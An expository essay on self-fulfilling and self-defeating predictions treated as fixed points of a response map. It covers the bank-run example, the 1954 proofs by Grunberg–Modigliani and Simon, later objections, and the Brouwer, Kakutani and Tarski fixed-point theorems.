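# Self-fulfilling predictions as fixed points, and which one a predictor makes

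## How a forecast can change what it forecasts

A self-fulfilling prediction helps to bring about the event it describes. If a newspaper reports that a bank will probably suffer a run, depositors who read the report may rush to withdraw their money and so cause the run. Other predictions make the event they describe less likely. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of how machine learning deals with such effects, gives an example of each kind. When a video platform's model predicts that a visitor will like a video, the platform displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. When a traffic service predicts that a route will be quiet, drivers switch to that route and it fills up. Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, coined the term for beliefs that are false at first and come true because people act on them.

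Both kinds of prediction create the same difficulty for a forecaster. Publishing a forecast changes the outcome, so a number that was right beforehand may be wrong afterwards, and publishing a corrected number changes the outcome again. To be accurate, a forecast has to match the outcome that occurs after people react to it. If a function gives the outcome that follows from each published forecast, an accurate forecast is a fixed point of that function, meaning a value that the function sends back to itself. Depending on how people react, there may be one such forecast, several or none.

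### Public and private predictions

The basic terms come from *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954), which separates private predictions from public ones. A public prediction can affect the outcome because it reaches the people it concerns, while a private one is kept from them and so cannot.

Rochberg's (1967) RAND Corporation paper, *Some Comments on the Problem of Self-Affecting Predictions*, counts a prediction as public if someone who might affect its accuracy knows that the forecaster has made it. By that definition, a confidential memo predicting interest rates is public if its three readers set those rates. An eclipse forecast isn't public even on a newspaper's front page, because readers can't affect the eclipse.

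Withholding a forecast can also affect the outcome, because people who are waiting for one may treat its absence as a forecast. In one of Rochberg's examples, the coach of the weaker basketball team declines to predict the result, and his players conclude that he expects a heavy defeat.

A private prediction is accurate if it matches the baseline, whereas a public prediction has to match what happens after it is announced. The baseline is the outcome to expect if nobody announces a forecast.

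### The response map

Let p be the forecast and f(p) the outcome that follows when the forecaster announces p. The function f is the response map. A forecast is self-consistent if f(p) = p, meaning that the outcome after the announcement matches the forecast.

The graph of f has the announced forecast on the horizontal axis and the resulting outcome on the vertical axis, both running from 0 to 1. Outcome and forecast are equal along the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right, so the self-consistent forecasts are the points where the graph meets this diagonal. The outcome exceeds the forecast where the graph lies above the diagonal and falls short where the graph lies below.

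The response map f depends on who hears the forecast, how many of them believe it, and what the believers then do. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that a price forecast leads to a different price when suppliers only half believe it than when they believe it fully, so the accurate forecast differs too. The map is therefore specific to a forecaster and an audience, and it differs between a president and a local business columnist who predict the same recession.

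The forecaster will also be unsure of things that don't depend on the forecast, and can account for these by averaging over them. Suppose that after a given announcement the chance of a bank run is 5% if the government guarantees deposits that week and 35% if it does not, and that the two cases are equally likely. Then f(p) for that announcement is the average, 20%.

Readers make their decisions after the announcement, so the probability that matters to them is f(p), not the baseline, which describes the situation before it. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) observe in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that if the gap between p and f(p) could be of any size, a reader could draw no useful conclusion from the forecast, because the real probability might be much higher or lower than the reported one.

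### When the forecast is a probability

Anyone can compare a forecast of a price or vote share with the result. Probabilities are harder to check. When p is the announced probability of a bank run, f(p) is also a probability, and people can observe only whether a run happens. If a newspaper announces 30% and a run follows, the announcement may still have been exactly right, since events with a probability of 30% happen about three times in ten.

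A probability forecaster can have a good record over many events. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, uses the standard test, calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if, for each value of v, a fraction v of the events given probability v occur. For example, ten runs among a hundred banks, each given a 10% chance of a run, would be consistent with calibration. A single run or quiet week can't show whether the 10% forecast was right.

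When a forecast influences the outcome, a record of what happened after announcements of 30% is evidence only about f(0.3), unless we make further assumptions. If the record shows that 30% was wrong, it doesn't show which number would have been right, because announcing a new number would produce a new response.

### A bank run with three accurate forecasts

Oesterheld and colleagues give an example that contains most of what is puzzling about the subject. A newspaper has an AI system that estimates the probability that a certain bank will suffer a run, and readers use the published figure when they decide whether to withdraw their money. With p as the announced probability of a run, the response map is

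f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The formula is made up for illustration and isn't based on any bank's data. In the paper, f(p) is strictly the probability that a well-informed expert would assign to the run, given that the expert announces p. The example treats f(p) as the real probability of the run, which is easier to follow and is correct if the expert knows enough.

If the newspaper announces a 30% chance of a run, the three brackets become 0.2, −0.3 and −0.6, and their product is 0.036. Multiplying by 1.5 gives 0.054, and subtracting this from 0.3 leaves 0.246. The chance of a run is then 24.6%, so the newspaper has overstated the danger. If it announces 70%, the brackets become 0.6, 0.1 and −0.2, their product is −0.012, and f(0.7) = 0.7 + 0.018 = 0.718. The chance is then 71.8%, so the newspaper has slightly understated the danger.

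| Announced probability p | Probability of a run f(p) | Gap f(p) − p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.081 | +0.081 |
| 0.1 | 0.100 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.158 | −0.042 |
| 0.3 | 0.246 | −0.054 |
| 0.5 | 0.476 | −0.024 |
| 0.6 | 0.600 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.718 | +0.018 |
| 0.8 | 0.821 | +0.021 |
| 0.9 | 0.900 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.946 | −0.054 |

The gap is zero at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. There are no other self-consistent forecasts between the rows, because f(p) = p holds only when 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9) equals zero, which requires one of the factors to be zero. All three forecasts are equally accurate, but repeated revision would move a forecast away from 0.6 and towards 0.1 or 0.9.

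The example also shows how a correct private prediction can become wrong when it is published. Suppose the baseline is 0.2, meaning that one in five banks of this kind suffers a run when the newspaper prints no forecast. The response map does not include this number because it covers only what follows an announcement. An analyst who writes 0.2 in a notebook is right. If the newspaper prints 0.2, the probability drops to 0.158, so the printed figure is wrong. Printing 0.158 instead would also be wrong, because f(0.158) is about 0.129.

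No announcement in the table misses by more than 8.1 percentage points, yet the probability of a run ranges from about 8% to almost 95%, depending entirely on what the newspaper prints. A forecaster can therefore be nearly right whatever the announcement and still greatly influence the result, so a good record is no evidence that a forecast was harmless or had no effect.

Small gaps are also hard to detect. If the newspaper announced 30% for many banks that all responded according to this map, it would need roughly 250 of them before the difference between 30% and 24.6% reached twice the standard error, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously. At 70%, where the gap is only 1.8 points, it would need about 2,500.

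Oesterheld and colleagues describe their map as monotonic, which here means that a higher forecast never lowers the chance of a run. This is very slightly wrong, because the curve falls by around a hundredth of a percentage point before it turns up at about p = 0.007. The error doesn't affect the example.

### Flat, falling and broken maps

The bank-run map rises because fear of a run gives people a reason to join it. Other situations produce other shapes.

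The simplest graph of f is a flat line. If people do not care about the forecast, or cannot do anything about it, f(p) is the same number for every p, say 0.3. The graph meets the diagonal once, at 0.3, which is also the baseline. In a passage that Rochberg quotes, Grunberg and Modigliani treat this as the first of two cases, in which people do not react and the correct public and private predictions are the same.

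A contrarian response, in which a higher forecast lowers the outcome, gives a graph that slopes downwards. Palacio-Vera contrasts bank runs, where people do what they expect others to do, with traffic jams, where they do the opposite. Suppose a traffic service announces a probability p of a jam on some road, and the actual probability is then f(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p. An announcement of 20% attracts drivers and raises the probability to 68%, while an announcement of 80% deters them and lowers it to 32%. The service can still forecast correctly by announcing 50%, which leads to a probability of exactly 50%. Drivers react to that forecast too, and their reaction makes it correct. It is the only self-fulfilling forecast, because the graph falls while the diagonal rises, so they can cross only once.

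A jump in the graph can leave no accurate forecast. Suppose a central bank offers emergency loans whenever the announced probability of a run reaches 50%, and that a run has a 10% probability with the loans and a 90% probability without them. Every announcement below 50% is then too low, and every announcement of 50% or more is too high, because the graph jumps from above the diagonal to below it without touching it. A jump that stayed on one side of the diagonal would not rule out an accurate forecast.

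A response map for an election could easily rise over one stretch and fall over another. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) deals with prediction markets, exchanges where people trade contracts that pay out if a certain event occurs. It argues that a market price can raise the chance of the outcome it favours, most probably when there is no strong rival signal, such as polls. The same price can hurt the favourite if supporters think victory is certain and stay at home, or if it motivates the other side.

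### Existence, discovery and choice

Discussions of self-fulfilling predictions often confuse three separate questions. One is whether an accurate public forecast exists. For the bank, we can answer this with algebra. For the central bank with its threshold, no such forecast exists. Economists proved in 1954 that one exists whenever the response map is continuous and the outcome stays within fixed limits, so a forecast can influence its outcome and still be accurate.

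The newspaper may be unable to find the accurate forecast because it does not have the formula. At best, it has a record of what happened after the figures it chose to print. Palacio-Vera notes that in Grunberg and Modigliani's model the forecaster must know every equation, including how far people will believe the announcement, so an accurate forecast may exist without forecasters ever learning what it is. Perdomo similarly complains that the 1954 proofs establish that accurate predictions exist but give no efficient way to find them. He supplies a method for finding calibrated predictions, but argues that the ones it finds are often undesirable.

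More than one forecast can be accurate if making it helps bring it about. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a paper on the risks of using AI systems as predictors, describes a model that forecasts a fall in the stock market. Investors sell because of the forecast, and the market falls. The forecast was correct, but a forecast of steady prices might have been just as correct, so the model's accuracy does not explain why it predicted a fall.

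Suppose two newspapers each cover a hundred banks that respond according to the map above. One always announces a 10% chance of a run, and the other always announces 90%. Both are calibrated, and neither could improve its record by changing its figure, but about ten of the first newspaper's banks suffer runs, compared with about ninety of the second's.

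## The 1954 proofs that accurate public predictions exist

The first well-known argument about accurate public forecasts was that they are impossible. Oskar Morgenstern, an Austrian economist who later helped to found game theory, made it in his book *Wirtschaftsprognose* ("Economic Forecasting", 1928). He argued that if enough people believe an economic forecast, their reactions will make it fail. A reviewer in the Journal of Political Economy, in *Morgenstern on the Methodology of Economic Forecasting* (1929), counted the book among the rare ones that can force a field to change direction.

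### Morgenstern's impossibility claim

According to *It Is "In Principle" Impossible to Use Economic Theory and Statistics* (2020), a blog post about Morgenstern's views, he also thought economic samples were too small and too unlike one another for statistical induction, and he contradicted himself while attacking prediction from several angles. His argument from reactions is more radical than this complaint about forecasters' limited knowledge, because it would apply even to a forecaster who knew everything.

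Suppose a forecaster correctly expects a high price for wheat and says so. Farmers plant more, and the price drops. The forecaster could have foreseen this and announced a lower price instead, but farmers would have responded by planting less, so that forecast would have needed correcting too. At its strongest, the claim is that better data, better theory, and even perfect knowledge of how people react can't help, because a forecaster can use that knowledge only by announcing another number, which people will also react to.

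Morgenstern illustrated the point with a Conan Doyle story in which Professor Moriarty pursues Sherlock Holmes by train from London. Holmes can get off at Canterbury or travel on to Dover, and he escapes if Moriarty goes to the other station. If someone announced in front of both men that Holmes would go to Dover, Moriarty would go there and Holmes would get off at Canterbury. If the announcement were Canterbury, Moriarty would get off there and Holmes would travel on to Dover. Each man can also keep reasoning about what the other expects, with no obvious place to stop.

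The claim assumes that reactions work against a forecast, but not all forecasters of the time believed this. W. L. Crum, a Harvard professor, recalled that in the summer of 1929 the charts of the Harvard Economic Service, whose methods Morgenstern had attacked, pointed to a sharp downturn. Crum saw no reason for one in business conditions. He feared that if people believed a gloomy forecast from an influential service, their reaction could damage the markets and the economy and make the forecast come true, so he kept the finding out of the published report.

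The logic also has a gap. If every correction provokes a new reaction, a forecaster who keeps correcting may never reach an accurate number, but that doesn't mean no accurate number exists. Two papers published in 1954 used this gap to prove that accurate public predictions can exist.

### Grunberg and Modigliani's price forecast

In Palacio-Vera's account, Grunberg and Modigliani model the market in a typical commodity as a system of simultaneous equations and assume that the forecaster can solve it. A correct private prediction is therefore possible, so if a correct public prediction were impossible, the only reason would be that it was public.

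Suppliers in the model decide how much to produce based on the price they expect, and the public forecast affects that expectation. The forecast therefore changes supply, which changes the price. Grunberg and Modigliani combine these steps into a single response map f.

For example, suppose farmers grow 1,000 tonnes of wheat for every dollar of the price they expect, and the market price is $120 minus $1 for every 1,000 tonnes on sale. Without a forecast, farmers expect last year's price of $40, so they grow 40,000 tonnes, which sell at $80. The correct prediction, if kept private, is therefore $80.

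If the forecaster publishes $80 and farmers fully believe it, they grow 80,000 tonnes and the price is $40. If the forecaster publishes $40, they grow 40,000 tonnes and the price is $80. A forecaster who replaced each forecast with the price it produced would alternate between the two forever, as Morgenstern feared. But if the forecaster publishes $60, farmers grow 60,000 tonnes, which sell at $60.

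The accurate figure depends on how much farmers believe the forecaster. Here, farmers who half believe the forecaster expect a price midway between last year's and the announced one.

| How far farmers believe the forecast | Price after an announcement of p | Accurate public forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 80 | $80 |
| Half | 100 − 0.5p | about $66.67 |
| Fully | 120 − p | $60 |

Grunberg and Modigliani's proof assumes that the market price is bounded and that it varies continuously with the forecast. It doesn't need straight lines or any particular numbers. Bounded means that the price stays within fixed limits. In the wheat market, these are zero and $120, the price at which nobody buys. Continuous means that a small enough change in the forecast changes the price by as little as you like, so the price never jumps.

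The gap between the price and the forecast is f(p) − p. It is zero or positive when the forecast is $0, since the price can't be lower than that, and zero or negative when the forecast is $120, since the price can't be higher. The gap changes without jumping as the forecast rises from $0 to $120, so it must be zero at some forecast, and that forecast is accurate. Grunberg and Modigliani took this step from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a result in topology that also covers forecasts of several quantities at once.

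They concluded that the main difficulties of predicting social events are those of private prediction. If a forecaster can work out what would happen, including after each possible announcement, publishing the prediction need not make it wrong.

### Simon's election forecast

Herbert Simon, an American political scientist and economist, proved the same thing for elections in *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions* (1954). Perdomo notes that Simon said he learned of the problem from the economist Friedrich Hayek.

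Simon's argument uses three quantities: the share of voters who intend to support a candidate before the poll appears, the share the pollster publishes, and the share the candidate actually gets. In a bandwagon effect, voters move towards the candidate they expect to win, so the actual share rises with the published one. In an underdog effect, they move towards the expected loser, so the actual share falls as the published one rises. The published and actual shares both lie between 0% and 100%. If the actual share varies continuously with the published one, the argument from the wheat market applies without change, and there is some figure the pollster can publish that will match the vote.

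The pollster has to publish a figure that differs from the poll. Suppose 54% of voters intend to support a candidate, and publishing a figure of 50%, which names no favourite, would not change their intentions. Suppose also that each percentage point above 50 in the published figure moves the vote by half a point. This effect is invented to keep the arithmetic simple, and is far too strong to be realistic.

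With a bandwagon effect, the actual vote is 54 + 0.5(p − 50), where p is the published percentage. Publishing the poll's 54% produces a vote of 56%. Publishing 56% instead attracts another point of support, so the vote becomes 57%. The accurate prediction is 58%, which produces a vote of 58%. Morgenstern's chain of reactions is infinite here, but the corrections of 2 points, then 1, then a half, and so on add up to 4.

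With an underdog effect of the same strength, the vote is 54 − 0.5(p − 50). Publishing 54% produces 52%, and the accurate figure is about 52.7%. In both cases, if s is the number of points by which the vote moves for each published point, and s is not 1, then the accurate figure is

p = 50 + (54 − 50)/(1 − s).

If the underdog effect were strong enough, a truthful report of the poll could even predict the wrong winner. If s were −1.5 for figures near 50%, publishing 54% would reduce the vote to 48% and the favourite would lose. Publishing the formula's figure of 51.6% would produce a vote of 51.6%, so the favourite would win as predicted.

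The correction requires a pollster whose survey found 54% to print 58%, and anyone who compares the two figures will suspect fraud. Printing both figures with an explanation would be more open, but voters would then be reacting to a different announcement, which would have its own response map.

### What the proofs leave open

The 1954 proofs show that at least one accurate forecast exists, but not that there is only one. The bank-run map in the previous section satisfies both conditions and has three accurate forecasts. Neither proof gives a reason to choose the 10% forecast over the 90% one.

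The proofs also don't show how to find the forecast. A pollster who knew that 54% of voters supported a candidate, but not how voters would react to a published forecast, would know that some accurate figure existed but not whether to print more or less than 54%.

An accurate forecast can exist even if people don't believe it, but the forecaster has to know how much they believe it. If the wheat forecaster announces $60 expecting farmers to believe it fully, and they only half believe it, they expect $50 and the price is $70. Palacio-Vera contrasts this with the usual argument that competitive markets can allocate resources well without any authority having to collect so much information. He also describes how K. W. Rothschild extended the 1954 problem in 1964 to a farm market over many seasons. An accurate public forecast let the price settle under suitable conditions, but the price never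 reached equilibrium after an inaccurate one.

Palacio-Vera's own model partly avoids this problem. Some people in it do the opposite of what they expect others to do, as drivers do when they avoid a busy road, and everyone revises their expectations after each mistake. If there are enough such people and they correct only part of each error, behaviour settles at a level that doesn't depend on the forecast. A forecaster who predicts that level will eventually be right even if few people believed the prediction. The forecaster still has to know the level, and behaviour has to settle there before conditions change the level.

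Palacio-Vera reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about a group whose members all do what they expect others to do. He considers a forecaster who announces that seven eighths of the group will cooperate, knowing that the real share will be half that because people only partly believe the announcement. The announcement is false, but the forecaster's private prediction of seven sixteenths is correct. Palacio-Vera infers that no public prediction can be correct in this situation. But if the real share is half of whatever the forecaster announces, an announcement of zero would be correct, so an accurate forecast exists, as the 1954 argument requires. Nobody hoping for cooperation would want to make that forecast, however.

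The proofs guarantee only a modest kind of accuracy. Perdomo restates it as requiring that predictions and outcomes agree on average over all cases. A forecaster could meet this requirement while predicting too much support for a party in every city and too little in every village. Calibration is a stricter standard, and even stricter standards require calibration within each group, such as cities or villages. The 1954 papers do not cover these standards. This omission matters little for a single national vote share, but it matters a good deal for a forecaster who makes thousands of separate predictions.

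### Aubert's objections

In 1982 the Norwegian mathematician Karl Egil Aubert objected to Simon's proof. He argued that Simon should not have treated votes as continuous, because they come in whole numbers, and that mathematics cannot establish facts about the world, even about what is possible. He also considered the proof redundant, since experience already shows that public election forecasts can come true. The philosophy journal *Inquiry* published a paper by Aubert that year, followed by Simon's *Election Predictions: Reply*. Simon returned to the question in *On the possibility of accurate public prediction* (1997).

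Aubert was right that Brouwer's theorem doesn't apply to whole numbers, but this makes very little difference in a large electorate. Suppose that changing the published forecast by one vote never changes the result by more than nine votes. As the forecast rises one vote at a time from zero to the whole electorate, the result minus the forecast starts at zero or above, ends at zero or below, and changes by at most ten votes at each step. Where it reaches or crosses zero, one of two neighbouring forecasts must therefore be within five votes of the result, which is a negligible error in an electorate of a million.

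The objection holds for a single decision. Holmes can go only to Canterbury or Dover, so a forecast can be wrong whichever station it names. The cosmologist John Barrow repeated Aubert's point in *In short* (Barrow 1998), a letter to the Times Higher Education Supplement, insisting that Brouwer's theorem cannot apply to "discrete systems like choices". He was defending his book *Impossibility* against a reviewer, Steven Durlauf, who had written that this criticism of Simon missed the point. Barrow was right about the theorem, but Simon was forecasting a total over many voters, which can change in small steps even though each voter's choice is all or nothing.

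Aubert is right that mathematics cannot establish facts. Nobody can learn from Brouwer's theorem whether real voters react smoothly to polls. The proof shows only that if they do, an accurate public forecast exists. But that is enough to refute Morgenstern's claim that reactions make accurate forecasts impossible in principle, because refuting it requires only a consistent case in which people react and the forecast is still right.

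The charge of redundancy is weaker than it looks, for a similar reason. A published forecast may have come true because hardly anyone reacted to it, and Morgenstern could accept any number of such successes. Simon's argument covers forecasts that do change votes, and we can't identify those from past successes alone.

*Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (1982), a companion paper in the same issue of Inquiry, challenges what Simon meant his proof to achieve. Critics of the idea that all sciences share one method had argued that research on society, unlike physical research, interferes with what it studies. The paper argues that Simon's proof does not refute them, because its conclusion rests mainly on assumptions about what people and societies are like. It also objects to treating people's reactions to social knowledge as a marginal irregularity.

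Simon's proof assumes that voters' reactions form a fixed curve, which the pollster can study without changing it. If voters read about the pollster's method and change how they respond to polls, the curve changes too. The proof would still apply if the new curve were also continuous, but the pollster's earlier calculation might no longer be correct. So the critics have a reason to doubt that social prediction is just like physical prediction. But they have not shown that an accurate public forecast is impossible, which is the narrower claim Simon disputed.

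### Jordan's economies without a correct forecast

A more damaging result came from within economics, in Jordan's *On the Predictability of Economic Events* (1980), which continued Grunberg and Modigliani's inquiry with a model of a whole economy in which people trade under uncertainty. Jordan asked whether there is always a public prediction that would prove statistically correct if the people making economic decisions believed it. His main finding was that there may be none, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the prediction is based on a very narrow class of data.

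The 1954 arguments take the forecaster's information as given. Problems can arise if the forecaster gets information from the same market that the forecast affects. Here is an invented example, much simpler than Jordan's model. Suppose a harvest will be either good or bad, and a forecaster can learn which only from today's price. Without a forecast, the price is $10 if the harvest will be good and $12 if it will be bad, so the forecaster can infer the answer from the price and announce it. But suppose that once traders know the answer, they change their orders so that the price is $11 either way.

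The forecaster then cannot tell which harvest is coming, because a price of $11 is compatible with both. If the forecaster responds by announcing only that the harvest is uncertain, the prices separate into $10 and $12 again, and the announcement no longer matches what the price reveals. Neither policy gives a forecast that is statistically correct given the data. The information that the price gives about the harvest jumps from none to complete as soon as the two prices differ at all, even if supply and demand are both perfectly smooth.

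Jordan found that an accurate public forecast may no longer exist when forecasters use as much data as they can, which they naturally want to do. The 1954 theorem still holds wherever its conditions do, but his result limits what anyone can infer from it about real economies.

### How much of the claim survives

Morgenstern's argument does not prove that accurate public forecasts are impossible. Even if people react to every announcement and every correction, there can still be a forecast that their reactions make true. Such a forecast always exists when the total being predicted is bounded and responds continuously to the announced figure.

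The argument is much stronger as a warning to forecasters. If they keep correcting a published forecast to match the latest result, they may never reach an accurate one, as in the wheat market. An accurate forecast may not even exist if the outcome is a single choice or if the forecast changes the data it uses.

Grunberg and Modigliani's conclusion that private prediction is the main difficulty seems too optimistic. To predict the wheat price privately, a forecaster needs to know what farmers will plant this year. A public prediction also requires knowing how much they would change their plans in response to an announcement that nobody has yet made. The theorem doesn't supply this knowledge, and Morgenstern's complaint about small and dissimilar samples applies fully to estimating it. Perdomo's recent algorithm doesn't require a known response map, but it has to learn from many observed outcomes,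 which Morgenstern thought economics could not provide.

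## What the Brouwer and Kakutani theorems require

The 1954 proofs rely on a theorem that L. E. J. Brouwer proved around 1910. For a single vote share or price, they need only its simplest case, which has a short proof.

### One number between 0 and 1

Let f be a continuous response map that takes each forecast in [0, 1] to an outcome in [0, 1]. As in the wheat market, the gap f(p) − p is at least 0 when p = 0 and at most 0 when p = 1. Because the gap is continuous, it must be zero somewhere. The earlier argument used this fact without proof, but repeatedly halving the interval proves it.

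If the gap at the midpoint of the interval is zero or positive, you keep the right half, and otherwise you keep the left half. The half you keep again has a gap of at least 0 at its left end and at most 0 at its right end, so you can keep halving in the same way. Both ends of the intervals approach a single number p*. Because the gap is never negative at the left ends and never positive at the right ends, by continuity it is neither negative nor positive at p*. The gap there is therefore zero, so f(p*) = p*.

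For the bank-run map, the gap at 0.5 is −0.024, so the search keeps the interval from 0 to 0.5. The gaps at 0.25 and 0.125 are also negative, while the gap at 0.0625 is +0.025. After four halvings the interval runs from 0.0625 to 0.125, and further halvings converge on 0.1. The search never reaches 0.6 or 0.9, although those forecasts are just as accurate.

### Forecasts over several outcomes

In a race between candidates A, B and C, a forecast is a list of three probabilities that add up to 1. These lists form a triangle, and each corner is the forecast that a particular candidate is certain to win. With n outcomes, the possible forecasts form the probability simplex, the set of all lists of n non-negative numbers that add up to 1.

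The halving proof doesn't work for the triangle. The gap is now a list of three numbers, and A's number can pass through zero while the forecast is still wrong about B and C.

By Brouwer's theorem, if C is a compact convex set in a finite-dimensional space and f is a continuous map from C into itself, then f(p) = p for some p in C. A compact set is bounded and includes its boundary. A convex set contains the line segment between any two of its points. The simplex of probability distributions over n outcomes is both compact and convex, so a continuous response map on it always has a self-consistent forecast, as Oesterheld and colleagues note.

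Suppose voters rally behind whoever is best placed to stop the favourite. B is best placed to stop A, C to stop B, and A to stop C. To keep the arithmetic simple, let each candidate's announced probability pass in full to the candidate best placed to stop them, so that announcing (a, b, c) produces (c, a, b). A forecast of 70%, 20% and 10% then leads to probabilities of 10%, 70% and 20%. The only accurate forecast gives each candidate one third.

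### Sperner's lemma

Roughgarden (2017), in *Barbados Lectures on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*, outlines a proof of Brouwer's theorem that turns it into a colouring problem. The proof divides the triangle of forecasts into many small triangles, whose corners are also forecasts. It colours each corner red if it overstates A's chances, green if it overstates B's and blue if it overstates C's, using either colour if it overstates two. If a corner overstates nobody's chances, the search is over, because the forecast and the outcome both add up to 1 and so the forecast must be exactly right.

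A forecast of certain victory for A can overstate only A's chances, so A's corner of the large triangle is red. B's corner is green and C's is blue for the same reason. Forecasts along the side between A and B give C no chance, which can't be an overstatement, so every point there is red or green. Each of the other two sides also has only the colours of its two corners.

Sperner's lemma is that any colouring of this kind contains a small triangle whose three corners all have different colours. We can think of the small triangles as rooms, and of each of their sides with one red end and one green end as a door. The side of the large triangle from A to B starts red and ends green, so the colour changes an odd number of times along it, and each change is a door to the outside. The other two sides of the large triangle have no doors. A room with all three colours has exactly one door, a room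 with red and green corners but no blue has two, and every other room has none.

Someone who walks in from outside and leaves each room by its other door can't come back to a room they have passed through, because it would need a third door. The walk therefore ends either outside again or in a room with only one door, which must have all three colours. Walks that end outside use up the outer doors in pairs. Since the number of outer doors is odd, at least one walk ends in a three-coloured room.

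The corners of that room are nearly identical forecasts, but one overstates A, one overstates B and one overstates C. Because the response is continuous, the forecast at the centre can't understate any candidate by much, and because its errors add up to zero, it can't overstate any by much either. If the outcome never moves more than twice as far as the forecast, and the rooms have sides of length 0.005, the central forecast understates no candidate by more than 1.5 percentage points and overstates none by more than 3. As the rooms get smaller, these errors shrink towards zero, and the central forecasts have a limit point that is exactly accurate.

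The same argument works for any number of outcomes. Roughgarden adds that we can stretch any compact convex set into a simplex of the same dimension without tearing it, so the result holds for all such sets.

### Dropping the conditions one at a time

Roughgarden gives a map with no fixed point for each condition that Brouwer's theorem needs, and all of these failures can happen in forecasting.

The central bank's 50% threshold for emergency loans violates the **continuity** condition. Roughgarden's example of a discontinuous function adds 1/2 to every number and subtracts 1 if the total reaches 1. Used as a response map, it would make every forecast wrong by exactly 50 percentage points.

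**Boundedness.** Suppose bidders treat an auction house's estimate as a minimum, and a painting sells for $1,000 more than the estimate. No estimate is accurate if bids can rise without limit. But if nobody can pay more than $5 million, an estimate of $5 million is accurate.

The theorems require the set of possible forecasts to include its boundary. Suppose the chance of a petrol shortage is always half the announced probability. The only accurate forecast is zero, so a forecaster who refuses to announce zero cannot make an accurate forecast. This hardly matters in practice, since an announcement of 0.1% would be wrong by only 0.05 percentage points.

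**Convexity.** In the three-way race above, suppose a newspaper publishes only forecasts that give some candidate at least 50%. The permitted forecasts form a triangle with a hole in the middle. The response map still takes permitted forecasts to permitted ones, but the only accurate forecast, one third each, lies in the hole. Roughgarden's example is a rotating ring. Convexity is stricter than necessary, because Brouwer's conclusion can still hold for a set with a dent in its edge, but it can fail when the set has a hole.

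**Mapping the set into itself.** Suppose a ministry forbids its economists to forecast inflation above 3%, and inflation equals 3% plus 0.4 times the published forecast. Every permitted forecast from 0% to 3% is too low. The accurate forecast is 5%, which the economists aren't allowed to publish.

If a condition fails, an accurate forecast may still exist, but the theorem no longer guarantees one. When the forecaster can publish any probability, every condition except continuity holds automatically, so whether an accurate probability forecast exists usually depends on whether the audience's response jumps as the forecast changes.

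### Kakutani's theorem and indifferent crowds

A jump often arises because many people switch at the same point. Suppose every driver in a town takes the motorway if the announced probability of a jam there is below 40%, and the back road if it is above 40%. The actual probability of a jam rises linearly with the share of drivers who take the motorway, from 10% if nobody does to 90% if everyone does.

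If the forecast probability of a jam is exactly 40%, drivers don't mind which road they take. Any share of them might choose the motorway, so the actual probability of a jam could be anything from 10% to 90%. The response to this forecast is therefore a set of probabilities rather than a single one.

In 1941 the mathematician Shizuo Kakutani extended Brouwer's theorem to responses of this kind. Let φ(p) be the set of outcomes that could follow an announcement of p, where p and the outcomes all belong to the same compact convex set. Kakutani proved that some forecast p belongs to its own set φ(p) if two conditions hold:

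- For every p, the set φ(p) is non-empty and convex.
- The graph of φ is closed. If a sequence of forecasts approaches p, and possible outcomes of those forecasts approach q, then q is a possible outcome of p.

The halving proof still works for forecasts between 0 and 1, and it shows why both conditions are needed. At each midpoint, we pick any possible outcome and use it to choose which half to keep, so that the left end always has a possible outcome at or above the forecast and the right end has one at or below it. As the interval shrinks to a point p*, the closed graph ensures that φ(p*) contains an outcome at or above p* and one at or below it. Convexity then ensures that φ(p*) contains everything between them, including p*.

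In the traffic example, 40% belongs to its own set because a jam has exactly that probability if 37.5% of drivers take the motorway. Convexity means that the crowd must be able to mix its responses. If all the drivers followed one navigation app that sent everybody the same way, a forecast of 40% could lead only to a 10% or 90% chance of a jam, and no forecast would be accurate. A closed graph means that indifferent drivers can't simply choose by habit. If they always took the motorway, a forecast of 40% would lead to a 90% chance of a jam, any higher forecast would lead to a 10% chance, and no forecast would be accurate.

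One person can mix responses by choosing at random. Suppose Holmes and Moriarty care only about whether they meet, and someone announces the probability that Holmes will travel on to Dover. If it is above 50%, Moriarty goes to Dover and Holmes gets off at Canterbury. If it is below 50%, they do the reverse. At exactly 50%, neither has a reason to prefer one station, and the forecast is accurate if Holmes tosses a coin.

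Kakutani's conclusion is weaker than Brouwer's because it shows only that the outcome could match the forecast. Indifferent drivers have no reason to divide so that exactly 37.5% take the motorway. The conclusion is more convincing if the model approximates a crowd of drivers who differ slightly. If their switching points were spread evenly between 35% and 45%, the response would be steep but continuous, and a forecast of about 41.1% would be accurate without requiring any driver to be indifferent.

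Game theorists face the same difficulty because a player may have several equally good best responses. John Nash used Kakutani's theorem to prove that every finite game has an equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Roughgarden gives a proof that needs only Brouwer's theorem. He reduces each player's payoff by a penalty for moving far from their current strategy, which leaves a single best choice that varies continuously.

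### The Knaster–Tarski theorem

Tarski's fixed-point theorem does not require continuity, but it applies only if a higher forecast never lowers the outcome. Bronisław Knaster and Alfred Tarski proved a version for collections of sets in 1927, and Tarski published the general result in *A Lattice-Theoretical Fixpoint Theorem and Its Applications* (1955). A complete lattice is an ordered set in which every collection of elements has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. If a map f from a complete lattice into itself is increasing, meaning that x ≤ y implies f(x) ≤ f(y), then f has a fixed point, and there is always a least one and a greatest one.

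The numbers from 0 to 1 form a complete lattice, and the proof for them is short. Let u be the least upper bound of the collection of forecasts p with f(p) ≥ p, which includes 0. For each p in the collection, p ≤ u, so p ≤ f(p) ≤ f(u). Therefore f(u) is also an upper bound, and u ≤ f(u) because u is the least. Applying f to both sides gives f(u) ≤ f(f(u)), so f(u) is in the collection and can't exceed u. Hence f(u) = u. Every other fixed point is also in the collection, so u is the greatest. Reversing the inequalities gives the least fixed point.

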